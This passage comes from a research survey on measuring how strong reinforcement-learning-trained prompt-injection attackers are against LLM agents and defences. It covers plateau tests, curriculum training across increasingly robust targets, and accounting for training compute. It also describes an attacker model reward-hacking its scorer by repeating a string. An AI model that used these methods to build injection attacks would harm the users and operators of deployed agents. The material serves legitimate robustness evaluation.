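Search attacks also improve gradually. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, success rose smoothly with attack compute against both undefended classifiers and classifiers trained on attacked examples. In one spam-detection test, an attack using a millionth of the target's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time before the defensive training and less than 10% afterwards. Success was still rising with compute, so the lower rate applies only to that budget and isn't the attack's upper limit.

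### Ceiling and speed

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning changes as its budget grows, so its curve needs a different formula. The best evidence on such curves comes from mathematics training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. They fitted this S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

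R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used, and R₀ is the starting performance. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises around that point. The formula separates the best performance a method can reach from how quickly the method approaches it. The simpler curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to attack FLOPs also do this.

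Two hypothetical attackers show why this matters for deciding when to stop. Both start at zero with B = 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it by update 200. The slow one has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half of it by update 800.

| Updates | Fast attacker | Slow attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 1% |
| 200 | 30% | 5% |
| 400 | 48% | 18% |
| 800 | 56% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 58% | 62% |
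| 1,600 | 59% | 72% |
| 3,200 | 60% | 85% |

The fast attacker looks finished after 800 updates, since another 400 add only two points. A researcher who stops both attackers at 800 will pick the fast one, but the curves cross at about 1,080 updates, and by 3,200 the slow attacker leads by 25 points.

Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in real training runs. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Larger batches had the same effect. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model improved.

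Early results may not show whether an attacker is slow or has a low ceiling. Suppose a third attacker has a ceiling of only 20% and makes half its gain by update 367. After 100 updates its success rate is 1.4%, the same as the slow attacker's. After 200, it is at 4.6% and the slow attacker is at 5.3%, too close to tell apart in a test of 100 cases. After 800, the third attacker is at 17% and the slow one is at 45%.

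Once a run's reward curve has begun to bend, fitting a curve to it can help predict where the run will level off. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 0.65.

Before a reward curve starts to flatten, the formula fitted to it determines whether the projection has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears far beyond most runs' compute budgets. Some researchers therefore fit a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. This line and a formula with a ceiling both matched the observed data almost perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that a ceiling exists. Projections were reliable up to about twice the observed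 compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning.

Attack training schedules are short compared with the runs studied by Khatri and colleagues, who leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, partly because less stable runs often flatten prematurely during that period. Those hours cover about 1,000 updates with 768 answers each, or some 770,000 answers. The prompt-injection attackers of Shah and colleagues generated 19,200 candidates in their whole training. Writing an injection is a different task from solving mathematics problems, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a plateau in an attacker's reward could easily be early and temporary.

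### When the attack always or never succeeds

A trained attacker's reward can level off for at least four reasons: the attack nearly always succeeds, it never succeeds, the attacker now produces only a few different texts, or it has learned to exploit the scorer. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PISmith by some of the same researchers, gives a simple formula that explains why the curve is flat in the first two cases.

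Suppose a group contains K candidates, each with the same independent chance s of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)^K, and the chance that all succeed is s^K. Every other group is informative, so

share of informative groups = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The table applies this to groups of 16, the size that Shah and colleagues used for prompt injection. It holds s constant for 1,200 updates with one group each, though in a real run s would change as the attacker learned.

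| Chance of success per candidate | Informative groups | Number in 1,200 updates | Most that success could still rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 19 | 99.9 points |
| 1% | 14.9% | 178 | 99 points |
| 10% | 81.5% | 978 | 90 points |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 1,200 | 50 points |
| 90% | 81.5% | 978 | 10 points |
| 99% | 14.9% | 178 | 1 point |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 19 | 0.1 points |

An attacker with a 99.9% success rate gets the same share of informative groups as one with a 0.1% success rate, but it has almost nothing left to learn on these cases, so stopping loses almost nothing. At 0.1%, the attacker still has nearly everything to learn and hardly any successes to learn from, so a longer run, larger groups or a better starting point might change the result completely. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna, it never succeeded, but the same algorithm reached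 an ASR@10 of 87.5% when it started from an attacker trained on an easier model.

A run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible either. In another test, the team made ten attempts on each of 180 cases against GPT-5.6-Terra, and all 1,800 failed, but they note that the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 1,800 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, training with groups of 16 would produce about 32 informative groups in 1,200 updates, which might be enough for training to make progress.

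The formula applies to one case at a time, so researchers have to compute it for each case and then average the results. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an attack always succeeds on half of the cases and never succeeds on the other half. The average success rate is 50%, for which the formula predicts that nearly every group is informative, but none is. The reward curve is flat at 50%, which could be mistaken for a balance between attack and defence. A plot of success by case would show the split.

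### When the attacker narrows to a few texts

An attacker can also stop improving because its texts become too similar. Training makes successful texts more likely, so the first wording that works reliably can replace others that might work on more cases. Suppose one wording breaks 60 of 100 cases. As the candidates become near-copies of it, they succeed or fail together, which violates the formula's assumption of independence. Most groups then contain only successes (for the 60 cases) or only failures (for the other 40), so few are informative and the reward stays near 60%. Another wording might break some of the other 40, but the attacker now rarely produces one.

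*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which introduces a defence called RETA, documents this kind of narrowing. The researchers used RL-Hammer, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, to train an attacker against the open model Qwen3-4B. The generated attacks were concentrated on two templates.

To measure the trend during training, the team had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack and a judge score, from 0 to 1, how fully a fixed collection of known strategies explained it. Over five phases of 50 steps, the average score rose from 0.797 to 0.860, so the attacks increasingly resembled known ones. When the attacker also received a reward for strategies that earlier attacks explained poorly, the score fell from 0.777 to 0.659.

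This score measures resemblance to known strategies, which isn't quite the same as a lack of variety. An attacker that settled on a single new trick would also get a low score. The success rates reported next to these scores come from a separate set of attacks on defenders trained with the generated texts, so they don't show whether narrowing held back the attacker's own success. Comparing the candidates within each group would be a more direct check. If they become nearly identical while some cases remain unbroken, narrowing is a likely cause of the plateau.

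### When the attacker learns to please the scorer

A high, flat reward can also mean that the attacker has found a weakness in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this while attacking StruQ, the defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The attacker was trying to make the target produce a set phrase and was scored on how likely the target was to produce it, so it could earn partial credit before it succeeded.

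The attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but showed almost nothing about whether StruQ could resist an injected instruction. On a plot, such a run could look the same as one in which the attack nearly always succeeds. The team recommends scores that closely match real success, and it checked its successful attacks by hand.

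Researchers accept this risk because a strict success-or-failure score gives no sign of progress before the first success. Nasr and colleagues note this problem for their search attack, where a binary score would reduce the search to little more than random guessing. A graded score can rank one failure above another, so an attacker that has not yet succeeded can still learn from its attempts. However, the attacker can also improve its score without getting closer to a real success.

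Even a graded score can stay flat for a while. Against Data Sentinel, the detector that checks whether an input has hijacked the model, the attacker's scores were all low at first. Midway through training, the attacker found a few texts that got partly past the defence and quickly refined them, and the score jumped. Scores against the other defences rose more gradually. A rule that stopped training after a short flat stretch would have ended the Data Sentinel run before the jump, and the defence would have looked strong.

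### When the reward has extra terms

The formula for informative groups assumes that the reward depends only on success. Many attackers also earn or lose reward for other things, so the reward curve can rise and level off without a single successful attack.

The prompt-injection reward of Shah and colleagues, for example, includes a 0.1 bonus when the target completes the user's task and a 0.5 penalty for failed copies. Suppose every attack fails, the target completes the user's task half the time, and a fifth of the suffixes are copies. The average reward is then 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. If the attacker learns to stop copying and writes text so harmless that the target always completes the user's task, the average reward climbs to 0.10 and stays there. The attack success rate is still zero, even though the curve looks like that of a successful run that has saturated.

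The extra terms also allow groups to change the attacker's weights when they contain no information about which attacks succeed. Suppose each candidate has a 0.1% chance of success and, independently, a 50% chance of earning the bonus for the user's task. With 16 candidates per group, almost every group contains different rewards, so the training code changes the weights at nearly every step, even though only 1.6% of groups contain a successful attack. Researchers should therefore count informative groups using success alone.

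Terms outside the reward can have a similar effect. PISmith adds a bonus for varied wording and increases it when successes are rare. Yin and colleagues explain that this bonus can keep changing the attacker when every attempt fails, but training then has no successes to reinforce. Changes in the attacker's weights and the texts it writes therefore don't show that it is learning how to break the target.

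The RETA team reduces the problem by normalising each reward term separately. In a group where every attack fails, the success term contributes nothing, and a small weight keeps the other terms small. If one of four candidates earns a bonus with a weight of 0.1, its advantage is 0.17, whereas normalising the combined reward would make it 1.73. But the method then normalises once more over the whole batch, which could enlarge the bonus again if every attack in the batch fails.

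### A test for saturation

The claim "We trained until the reward saturated" is hard to check unless researchers state what they counted as flat. The rule below is a proposal that combines some published practices with settings researchers would need to adjust for their own experiments.

| Part of the test | Proposed setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | success on validation cases, scored by the judge used in the final test | held-out measurement is published practice; using the final judge is a proposal |
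| Smoothing window for training reward | one full pass over the training cases | proposal |
| Minimum gain | 2 percentage points | error margin from mathematics training; using it for attacks is a proposal |
| Patience | one doubling of the budget | published advice for image attacks; using it for trained attackers is a proposal |
| Seeds | at least three separate training runs | published practice |
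| Signal check | number of training cases without a single success | proposal, based on the informative-group formula |

An attacker passes the test at budget C if doubling the budget to 2C raises its validation success by less than two points, and if its successes are real and spread over most of the cases.

Khatri and colleagues evaluate their models every 100 updates on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. Attackers should also be tested on cases kept out of training. In the setup of Shah and colleagues, training reward can rise because the attacker sees its best earlier suffix for a case, even if it has become no better at new cases. These validation cases should also be separate from the final test cases, so that researchers don't choose the stopping point using the same results they report.

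Success per attempt is a better measure here than ASR@8 or ASR@10. A measure that allows many attempts can reach 100% while the attacker is still improving, and on 100 cases it can change only in steps of one percentage point.

Training reward is still worth plotting beside validation success. If the reward keeps rising while validation success stays flat, the attacker may be memorising its training cases, collecting bonuses or exploiting the scorer. Scoring the texts that earned the reward with the final judge separates memorisation from the other two.

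The reward from a single group is very noisy, so the curve needs to be smoothed over a window of many groups. With 16 candidates and a 50% chance of success, the standard error of one group's average is 12.5 points. Averaging over 100 groups reduces it to about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.8, nearly as large as the gain the test is meant to detect. The window should also cover every training case, because otherwise a stretch of easy cases would look like progress and a stretch of hard ones like a plateau. If the four repeats of each case come one after another, a full pass in the schedule of Shah and colleagues takes 400 updates. Their run then contains only three windows, which is very little evidence of a plateau.

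The minimum gain of two points comes from three identical runs by Khatri and colleagues, in which the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015. They rounded this up to an error margin of 0.02. Attackers may vary much more, as the checkpoints in *RL-ATTACK* did, so researchers should measure the variation in their own runs before choosing a threshold.

Most stopping rules wait a fixed number of updates, called the patience, for success to improve. This suits a curve that bends sharply but works badly for one that rises with the logarithm of compute. Suppose success rises by five points with every doubling of compute. It rises by five points between updates 100 and 200, but by only 0.6 between updates 1,100 and 1,200. A rule that requires two points per 100 updates would declare saturation soon after update 300, although success would rise by another ten points by update 1,200. Requiring two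 points per doubling avoids this mistake and follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues for attacks on image classifiers.

By the doubling rule, the fast attacker in the invented example above has saturated by 1,600 updates, because the next 1,600 add less than one point. The slow attacker gains 13 points over the same stretch, so the comparison isn't finished. The slow attacker meets the rule only at 6,400 updates, and confirming that takes a run of 12,800.

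The learning rate has to stay constant during this check, as it does after a short warm-up in the runs of Khatri and colleagues. Many training programs reduce the learning rate towards zero by the end of a run, which flattens the curve whether or not the attacker has reached its limit.

*Seeds.* Three runs can reveal large differences but leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose doubling the budget raises success by 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5 points in three runs. The average gain is 1.7 points, which is below the two-point threshold. But the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 4.4 points, so the data are also compatible with a gain of twice the threshold. Strictly, researchers should claim saturation only if the upper end is below the threshold. If it isn't, they can run more seeds or report that the result is uncertain.

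An attacker that never succeeds gains nothing when its budget doubles, so a test based only on gains would class it as having plateaued. Researchers should count the training cases on which the attacker has never succeeded. If it has failed on all of them, it had no successes to learn from, and the flat curve gives no information about the attack's ceiling. If it has never succeeded on 40 out of 100, the plateau describes only the other 60. Even 192 failed candidates on one case, the full number in the prompt-injection schedule of Shah and colleagues, would be compatible with a success chance of up to about 1.5% per candidate.

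The last step of the check is to read a sample of the successful texts, because you can't tell from the number of successes whether the judge is easy to fool. In the StruQ attack, reading twenty texts from the last window would probably have been enough to spot the repeated string.

Confirming a plateau at 1,200 updates with the doubling check takes another 1,200 updates, so researchers who test many combinations of target and defence may not have enough compute to run it on every one. They could run it on the combinations that matter most to their conclusions, and describe the other attackers as "stopped at 1,200 updates" instead of "saturated".

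## Whether a schedule set on an undefended model is long enough for a defended one

Researchers often train an attacker against the undefended model, see its reward flatten after T updates, and conclude that T updates are also a fair test of the defended model. That follows only if the attacker learns about as fast against both. A defence usually makes early successes rarer, and an attacker with success-or-failure rewards learns almost nothing until it has some successes. It may reach the end of the schedule while it is still improving, or before it has started to learn. Readers will then attribute the low success rate to protection, although some of the attacks would have succeeded with more training.

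This bias always makes the defence look stronger than it is. It is largest for defences that block the texts an untrained attacker tends to write, even if those defences do little against better attacks.

### How a delay can look like protection

In this invented example, every update multiplies the attacker's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.017. Against the undefended model, the attacker starts at 10% and reaches 99% after 400 updates, so the researchers set the schedule at 400. The defences in the other rows only lower the starting rate. The last column gives the average wait for a first success with groups of 16, if the attacker doesn't change before then.

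| Success rate at the start | After 400 updates | After 800 updates | Average wait for first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (undefended) | 99% | nearly 100% | 1 update |
| 1% | 90% | nearly 100% | 7 updates |
| 0.1% | 47% | nearly 100% | 63 updates |
| 0.01% | 8% | 99% | 625 updates |

At the end of the schedule, the defence in the last row seems to have cut the success rate from 99% to 8%, but after another 400 updates that protection is almost gone. The 8% also overstates the attack's success at the end of the schedule, because about half of all runs of that length would not produce a single success to learn from.

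The delay can also reverse the ranking of two defences. A defence that permanently protects 60% of cases but doesn't slow attacks on the rest would look much worse after 400 updates than the defence in the last row, with an attack success rate of 40% compared with 8%. It would look much better after 800 updates, when the rates would be 40% and 99%.

### Delays in real training runs

Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel shows such a delay, with scores that jumped only midway through training. The attacker ended up about as successful as it would have been against an undefended model. The published curve covers only Data Sentinel, so it's unclear how much sooner the same attacker would have succeeded without the defence.

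*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared easy and hard targets more directly. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, but its success rate stayed near zero against defended and commercial models "even after extensive training". A schedule based on the Llama curve would have made all of those models look safe.

The team's own method, RL-Hammer, removes GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and tests each candidate on an easy target as well as the robust one. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds on both, α (between 0 and 1) if it succeeds only on the robust target, and 1 − α if it succeeds only on the easy one. When every candidate fails on the robust target, some may still succeed on the easy one, so the attacker has something to learn from. RL-Hammer reached a 98% success rate on both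 GPT-4o and Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended version of Llama-3.1-8B.

That took a long schedule of 310 training goals, 40 passes and 8 candidates per group. One run tries 99,200 candidates, about five times as many as the prompt-injection schedule of Shah and colleagues. If α is 0.5, the average combined reward can level off at 0.5 without any success on the robust target, so researchers should plot success on that target separately.

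Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, used RL-Hammer with a fixed schedule to test a defence that trains an agent on explanations of its own mistakes under attack. They trained a separate attacker for each target and plotted its success over 20 passes. Success rose quickly against the undefended models. Against the defended Qwen3-8B, it stayed close to zero for most of the run, rose late, and ended at 17.0%. Versions of the defence without the analysis of mistakes ended at 60% to 65%, so the analysis clearly helps against an attacker with 20 passes. But success against the full defence was still rising when the run ended, and the plot doesn't show where it would level off.

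Twenty passes may be too few. Wen and colleagues, who introduced RL-Hammer, used 40 and reached a 98% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B. In the 20-pass runs against the same model on the same benchmark, the success rate rose throughout and ended above 60%. Differences in other settings may explain part of the gap.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* allows RL-Hammer 80 target calls per case, while there are 320 candidates per goal in the original schedule. After 80 independent failures on one case, the 95% upper bound on each candidate's chance of success is 3.7%, compared with 0.9% after 320 failures.

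### Different results from the same number of calls

The training method can also cause a flat curve against a defended model. In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues trained attackers in three ways against Meta-SecAlign-8B, using the same attacker model and the same 100 training cases. The success rates are averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Method | Target calls in training | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
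| Plain GRPO | 15,000 | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | about 30,000 | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 87% | 100% |

Half of RL-Hammer's calls go to the easy target, so each method called the defended model about 15,000 times. Under plain GRPO, the reward stayed near zero for the whole run. The attacker overfitted to the few texts that happened to succeed, and its candidates became so similar that it stopped finding others that worked.

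PISmith adds a bonus for varied wording and gives rare successes up to five times their usual weight in an update. ASR@1 was 9% without the bonus and 57% without the extra weight. Plain GRPO's 5% was therefore far below what an attacker could achieve with the same number of calls. Running plain GRPO for longer would probably not have helped much, because the attacker had already stopped exploring.

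The training method also changes comparisons between targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of single-step agent tasks, plain GRPO succeeded on 61% of attempts against GPT-4.1-nano and 11% against GPT-5-nano. PISmith succeeded on 100% and 95%, respectively. Researchers using only plain GRPO would have concluded that the models differed by 50 points in robustness, when most of that gap came from how hard each model was for the attacker to learn from.

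The choice of training cases can also limit the result. On AgentDojo, PISmith's ASR@10 against GPT-5-nano was 38% when the attacker trained on one group of office tasks and 75% when it also trained on tasks from a second benchmark. Training on the added tasks probably used more target calls, so some of the gain may come from the larger budget.

### Reaching a hard target through easier ones

Even PISmith fails if the attacker never has a first success. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, describes the same obstacle for prompt injection in general: random suffixes almost never trigger the exact tool call the attacker wants. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues tried to overcome this by training one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets.

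The final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker trained on 180 cases from the GitHub part of AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents, and then had ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 560 cases. Every run began with the same 4-billion-parameter attacker model and used PISmith at each stage, so the runs differed only in their series of targets.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
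|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

RL-Hammer, with Llama-3.1-8B as its easy target, also scored 0% on both Luna and Terra. A study that trained only against the final target would have given both models perfect robustness scores.

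The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 attempts against Terra when tested just before its Terra stage. In the same test, the attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded 1.9% of the time, or about 34 times across 11 cases. Those few successes were enough for the next stage to raise ASR@10 to 45.0%.

Training on an easier target helps only if the attacker learns something that also works on the harder one. The attacker that trained on GPT-4o-mini learned to contradict the user's request openly, a tactic that robust models tend to reject. Training on GPT-5-nano had already forced the attacker into a less confrontational approach, which later stages refined.

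### Was the total training equal?

Staged training also uses more compute, and the paper doesn't state how many updates each stage took. If all stages were equally long, the three-stage attacker trained for three times as long as the one that started directly on Terra. The rise from 0% to 45.0% therefore combines the effects of a better start and a longer run.

The fairest comparison is between the two-stage attackers that finished on Luna. If the stages were equally long, both attackers had the same total training, yet one reached an ASR@10 of 1.4% and the other 87.5%. The choice of first target accounts for nearly all of this gap. The paper reports only one result for each series, but a gap of 86 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

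For Terra, the evidence is less clear, because the weaker attacker had two stages and the stronger one had three. The weaker attacker also improved during its Terra stage, going from no successes in 1,800 attempts on the 180 GitHub cases to about 22 (1.2%), spread over four cases. Yin and colleagues recommend starting a stage whenever the attacker has some success against the next target, so by their standard this attacker was now ready for a second stage against Terra. Its success rate wasn't far below the 1.9% from which the other attacker improved sharply, though its successes covered fewer cases. Running the second stage would show whether the attacker needed Luna or just more time.

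Either way, a single stage against Terra was too short to show what the attacker could do. A common schedule may also have been too short against SecOPD, the defence by Peng and colleagues, which held a PISmith attacker to an ASR@10 of 9.0%. The attacker that had finished its training on Terra reached 87.1% against the SecOPD model on AgentDyn without any training on that model, while the untrained attacker scored 0%. The two studies used different test cases, so the 9.0% and 87.1% aren't directly comparable, but the 9.0% was a poor guide to how well SecOPD would resist a better-prepared attacker.

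### What zero successes can rule out

Consider an attacker that completes the prompt-injection schedule of Shah and colleagues without one success in 19,200 candidates. If the candidates are independent and each succeeds with chance p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^19,200

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/19,200, so researchers can be 95% confident that the attacker's success rate is below about 0.016%.

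This limit applies to a fixed attacker. An attacker rewarded only for success stays nearly fixed if it never succeeds. If bonuses or a variety term change it during the run, the limit applies to its average success rate over the run. The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent, so 19,200 near-copies of one text would rule out much less.

The limit doesn't apply to an attacker with a better start. Against Terra, one attacker failed 1,800 times in a row. Another began from the same model but took a different route, and it eventually succeeded on 18.3% of attempts.

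If a run has produced no successes, doubling the number of candidates only halves the upper limit on the success rate. Ruling out a success rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 candidates, or 18,750 updates with groups of 16. If the first 1,200 updates produce no successes, looking for a better starting point is usually a better use of compute than continuing.

### The case for keeping the common schedule

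Delay matters because someone who starts with the same attacker model and is limited to 19,200 target calls will do worse against a defence that slows learning. Using the same schedule for every defence ranks them by how well they resist such an attacker, which is useful when target calls are scarce or when developers want to compare several versions of a defence quickly.

The ranking is sound as long as researchers state how much compute the attacks used and what they started from. Researchers can fairly claim that "the attack succeeded on 37% of cases after 1,200 updates, starting from an untrained attacker with 1.5 billion parameters", but not that "the defence stops 63% of attacks", because that leaves out the conditions.

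However, an attacker may face the delay only once. Yin and colleagues tested their finished Terra attacker on six models it had never trained against. Its ASR@10 ranged from 21.8% to 95.4%, while the untrained attacker's never exceeded 0.2%. Anyone who obtains such an attacker avoids most of the delay. A defence that only slows learning would then lose its advantage, while one that permanently protects some cases would keep it. Attacks run on a common schedule can give the same result against both kinds of defence.

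### Checking the defended runs

Researchers can keep the common schedule and add checks to find out how much of a defence's advantage comes from slowing the attack rather than preventing it. The check that takes the least compute is to report how fast the attack's success rate was still rising at the end of each run, which needs no further training. For example, they could report how much success on validation cases rose over the last quarter of the schedule, with the learning rate held constant.

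Both the absolute and the relative rise matter. In the invented example, the attacker that starts at 0.1% goes from 14% to 47% in the last 100 updates, so it's obviously unfinished. The one that starts at 0.01% rises less than seven points, from 1.6% to 8.2%, but that is a fivefold increase, and almost all of its progress is still to come. The late rise that Wang and colleagues describe as slight could be the start of a similar climb.

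If the curve is still rising, the next step is to extend the defended run several-fold. One way to choose the length is to count the original 400 updates from when the attacker reaches the undefended run's starting success rate. In the example, the attacker that starts at 0.1% takes about 277 updates to reach 10%, so the schedule becomes 677 updates, by which time the attacker reaches 99%. This rule is a proposal and assumes that both attackers learn at the same speed from 10% onward, so checking that the curve has flattened is safer. The extension should apply to every defence in the comparison, because extending only one run would bring back the unequal treatment that a common schedule is meant to avoid.

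For runs with few or no successes, a warm start is more useful. Researchers who train a separate attacker for each cell already have several they could start from, including the one trained on the undefended version of the same model. They can test each attacker on the defended model before training it further. Testing one with ten attempts at each of 100 training cases takes 1,000 target calls, about 5% of the 19,200 in a full run.

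An attacker trained on the undefended model may be a good choice for attacking the defended one. When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker only on Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 43% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is built on the same model. But its success rate on GPT-4o was 0%, and they found that an attacker first trained on an easy model could stay near 0% even after further training on GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that transferred appeared only in the middle of training on the easy model, so it's worth testing intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one.

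Starting from an attacker that already has partial success can make a large difference. The Terra attacker had an ASR@10 of 35.5% against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 before any training on that model, and 82.3% after a further stage of training. To separate the effect of the better start from that of the extra training, researchers need a control run with the same total number of updates. If the warm-started attacker trains for 1,200 updates on the undefended model and 1,200 on the defended one, the control should train for 2,400 on the defended model.

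Repeating the runs with new random seeds matters most when successes are rare, because the time of the first success then depends largely on luck. At a success rate of 0.01%, about one run in seven would have no successes in 1,200 updates of 16 candidates. Another run might have one in the first hundred updates and spend the rest of the schedule building on it. Researchers should report each run separately. If two runs end at 0% and a third at 90%, the average is only 30%, even though the third run shows that the defence can be broken within the schedule.

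## Costs outside the training run

Two attackers can follow the same training schedule and still receive very different amounts of help. One team may have adjusted its attacker's settings for months, given it expert-written examples, built it on a larger model, or trained several attackers and kept the best one. A count of training updates includes none of this. The training itself is also hard to count toward a compute budget, because researchers can train an attacker once and then use it on any number of requests.

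### Spreading the training cost over requests

The simplest approach is to divide the training evenly among the requests that the attacker later handles:

cost per request = T / n + k

where T is the number of target calls in training, n is the number of requests, and k is the number of attempts at each one. The prompt-injection attackers of Shah and colleagues make 19,200 target calls in training and 8 attempts per case. Suppose a search attack needs no training but makes 100 calls for each request. The trained attacker becomes cheaper when 19,200/n + 8 falls below 100, which happens at 209 requests. The last column of the table shows the cost if researchers train three attackers and keep only the best.

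| Requests | Calls per request, one training run | Calls per request, three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,928 | 5,768 |
| 100 | 200 | 584 |
| 209 | 99.9 | 284 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 14 |

The number of test cases is a poor choice for n. Dividing by the 108 held-out cases in that experiment gives 186 calls per request, which makes the trained attacker appear to need nearly twice as many calls as the search. Someone who used the attacker on 10,000 requests would need about 10 calls per request. But if the developer updated the target and the attacker stopped working after 50 requests, the figure would be 392. If researchers report T and k separately, readers can choose an n that fits the threat they care about.

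The formula also assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. Dividing by the attack success rate (ASR) gives the compute per success, (T/n + k) / ASR, which depends on the number of test cases, n, because the training compute is spread across them. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, uses this measure without the training term, so n cancels out.

Leaving out training can also exaggerate the effect of a defence. *TRACE* divides the cost per success on the defended model by the cost per success on the undefended one. Suppose an attack averages 2 calls per request on the undefended model and always succeeds, while on the defended model it averages 8 calls per request and succeeds on 40% of requests. That is 2 and 20 calls per success, so the defence appears to multiply the calls needed by ten. Spreading 19,200 training calls over 100 requests adds 192 calls to each request, which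 raises the figures to 194 and 500 calls per success and lowers the ratio to 2.6.

Leaving one-time preprocessing and training out of an attack's reported time is sometimes harmless. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) leaves out both when it reports the time its attack takes to generate one prompt, but the training is for a small linear classifier and takes tens of seconds. For an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the same rule would leave out most of the compute.

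Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of training compute in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*. Their attack targets models that read images. It first searches for a good instruction prompt, then trains a 32-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO. They convert every step into equivalent language-model tokens, including the generation of attack images, which accounts for about 97% of the compute. They run the prompt search seven times and keep the best prompt, but count all seven searches (775 million tokens). Adding 7,680 training attempts brings the total to 6.34 billion tokens.

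The trained attacker gets two rounds per request, while the strongest search baseline gets three. The team's figure for one attempt without training is about 708,000 tokens. If each round of either attack uses that many, the trained attacker saves enough tokens to offset its training after about 8,950 requests, more than five times the 1,680 in the test. It also succeeded more often against GPT-4o (82.0% to 61.9%), so measured by tokens per success, it offsets its training after about 4,500 requests.

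### Training a new attacker for every request

AutoInject, which Chen and colleagues introduced in February 2026, trains a new attacker for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's instruction, so the pairings share no training. The attacker is a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It writes suffixes of up to 30 tokens in groups of eight, and GRPO updates it on the results. Training ends when a suffix triggers the attacker's instruction and leaves the user's task intact, or after 260 target calls. For 77 or more requests, a shared attacker with 19,200 training calls and 8 attempts per request would use fewer calls in total than AutoInject would at its maximum of 260 per request.

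Random suffixes almost never succeed, so AutoInject's reward also includes GPT-4o-mini's judgement of whether each new suffix looks more promising than the best one so far. This judgement counts for less as training proceeds.

The team compared AutoInject with two searches that had the same 260 target calls. One randomly replaces tokens in the best suffix found so far. The other is a version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search that uses AutoInject's small attacker model instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 260 calls instead of 800. All test pairs come from AgentDojo.

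| Target | Test pairs | AutoInject | Evolutionary search | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 144 (banking) | 36.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 949 | 11.5% | – | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 949 | 48.0% | – | 45.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 949 | 58.0% | – | 34.0% |

On the two small open models, AutoInject did no better than evolutionary search, given the 95% interval of 32% to 53% around its 42.5% success rate. It was clearly ahead on GPT-5-nano. Much of that lead came from training the attacker's weights, since success on the banking pairs fell from 36.6% to 19.4% when the team froze the weights and kept the rest of the method. AutoInject also succeeded on 7 of 32 hard pairs against the defended model Meta-SecAlign-70B, where no hand-written template succeeded on more than one.

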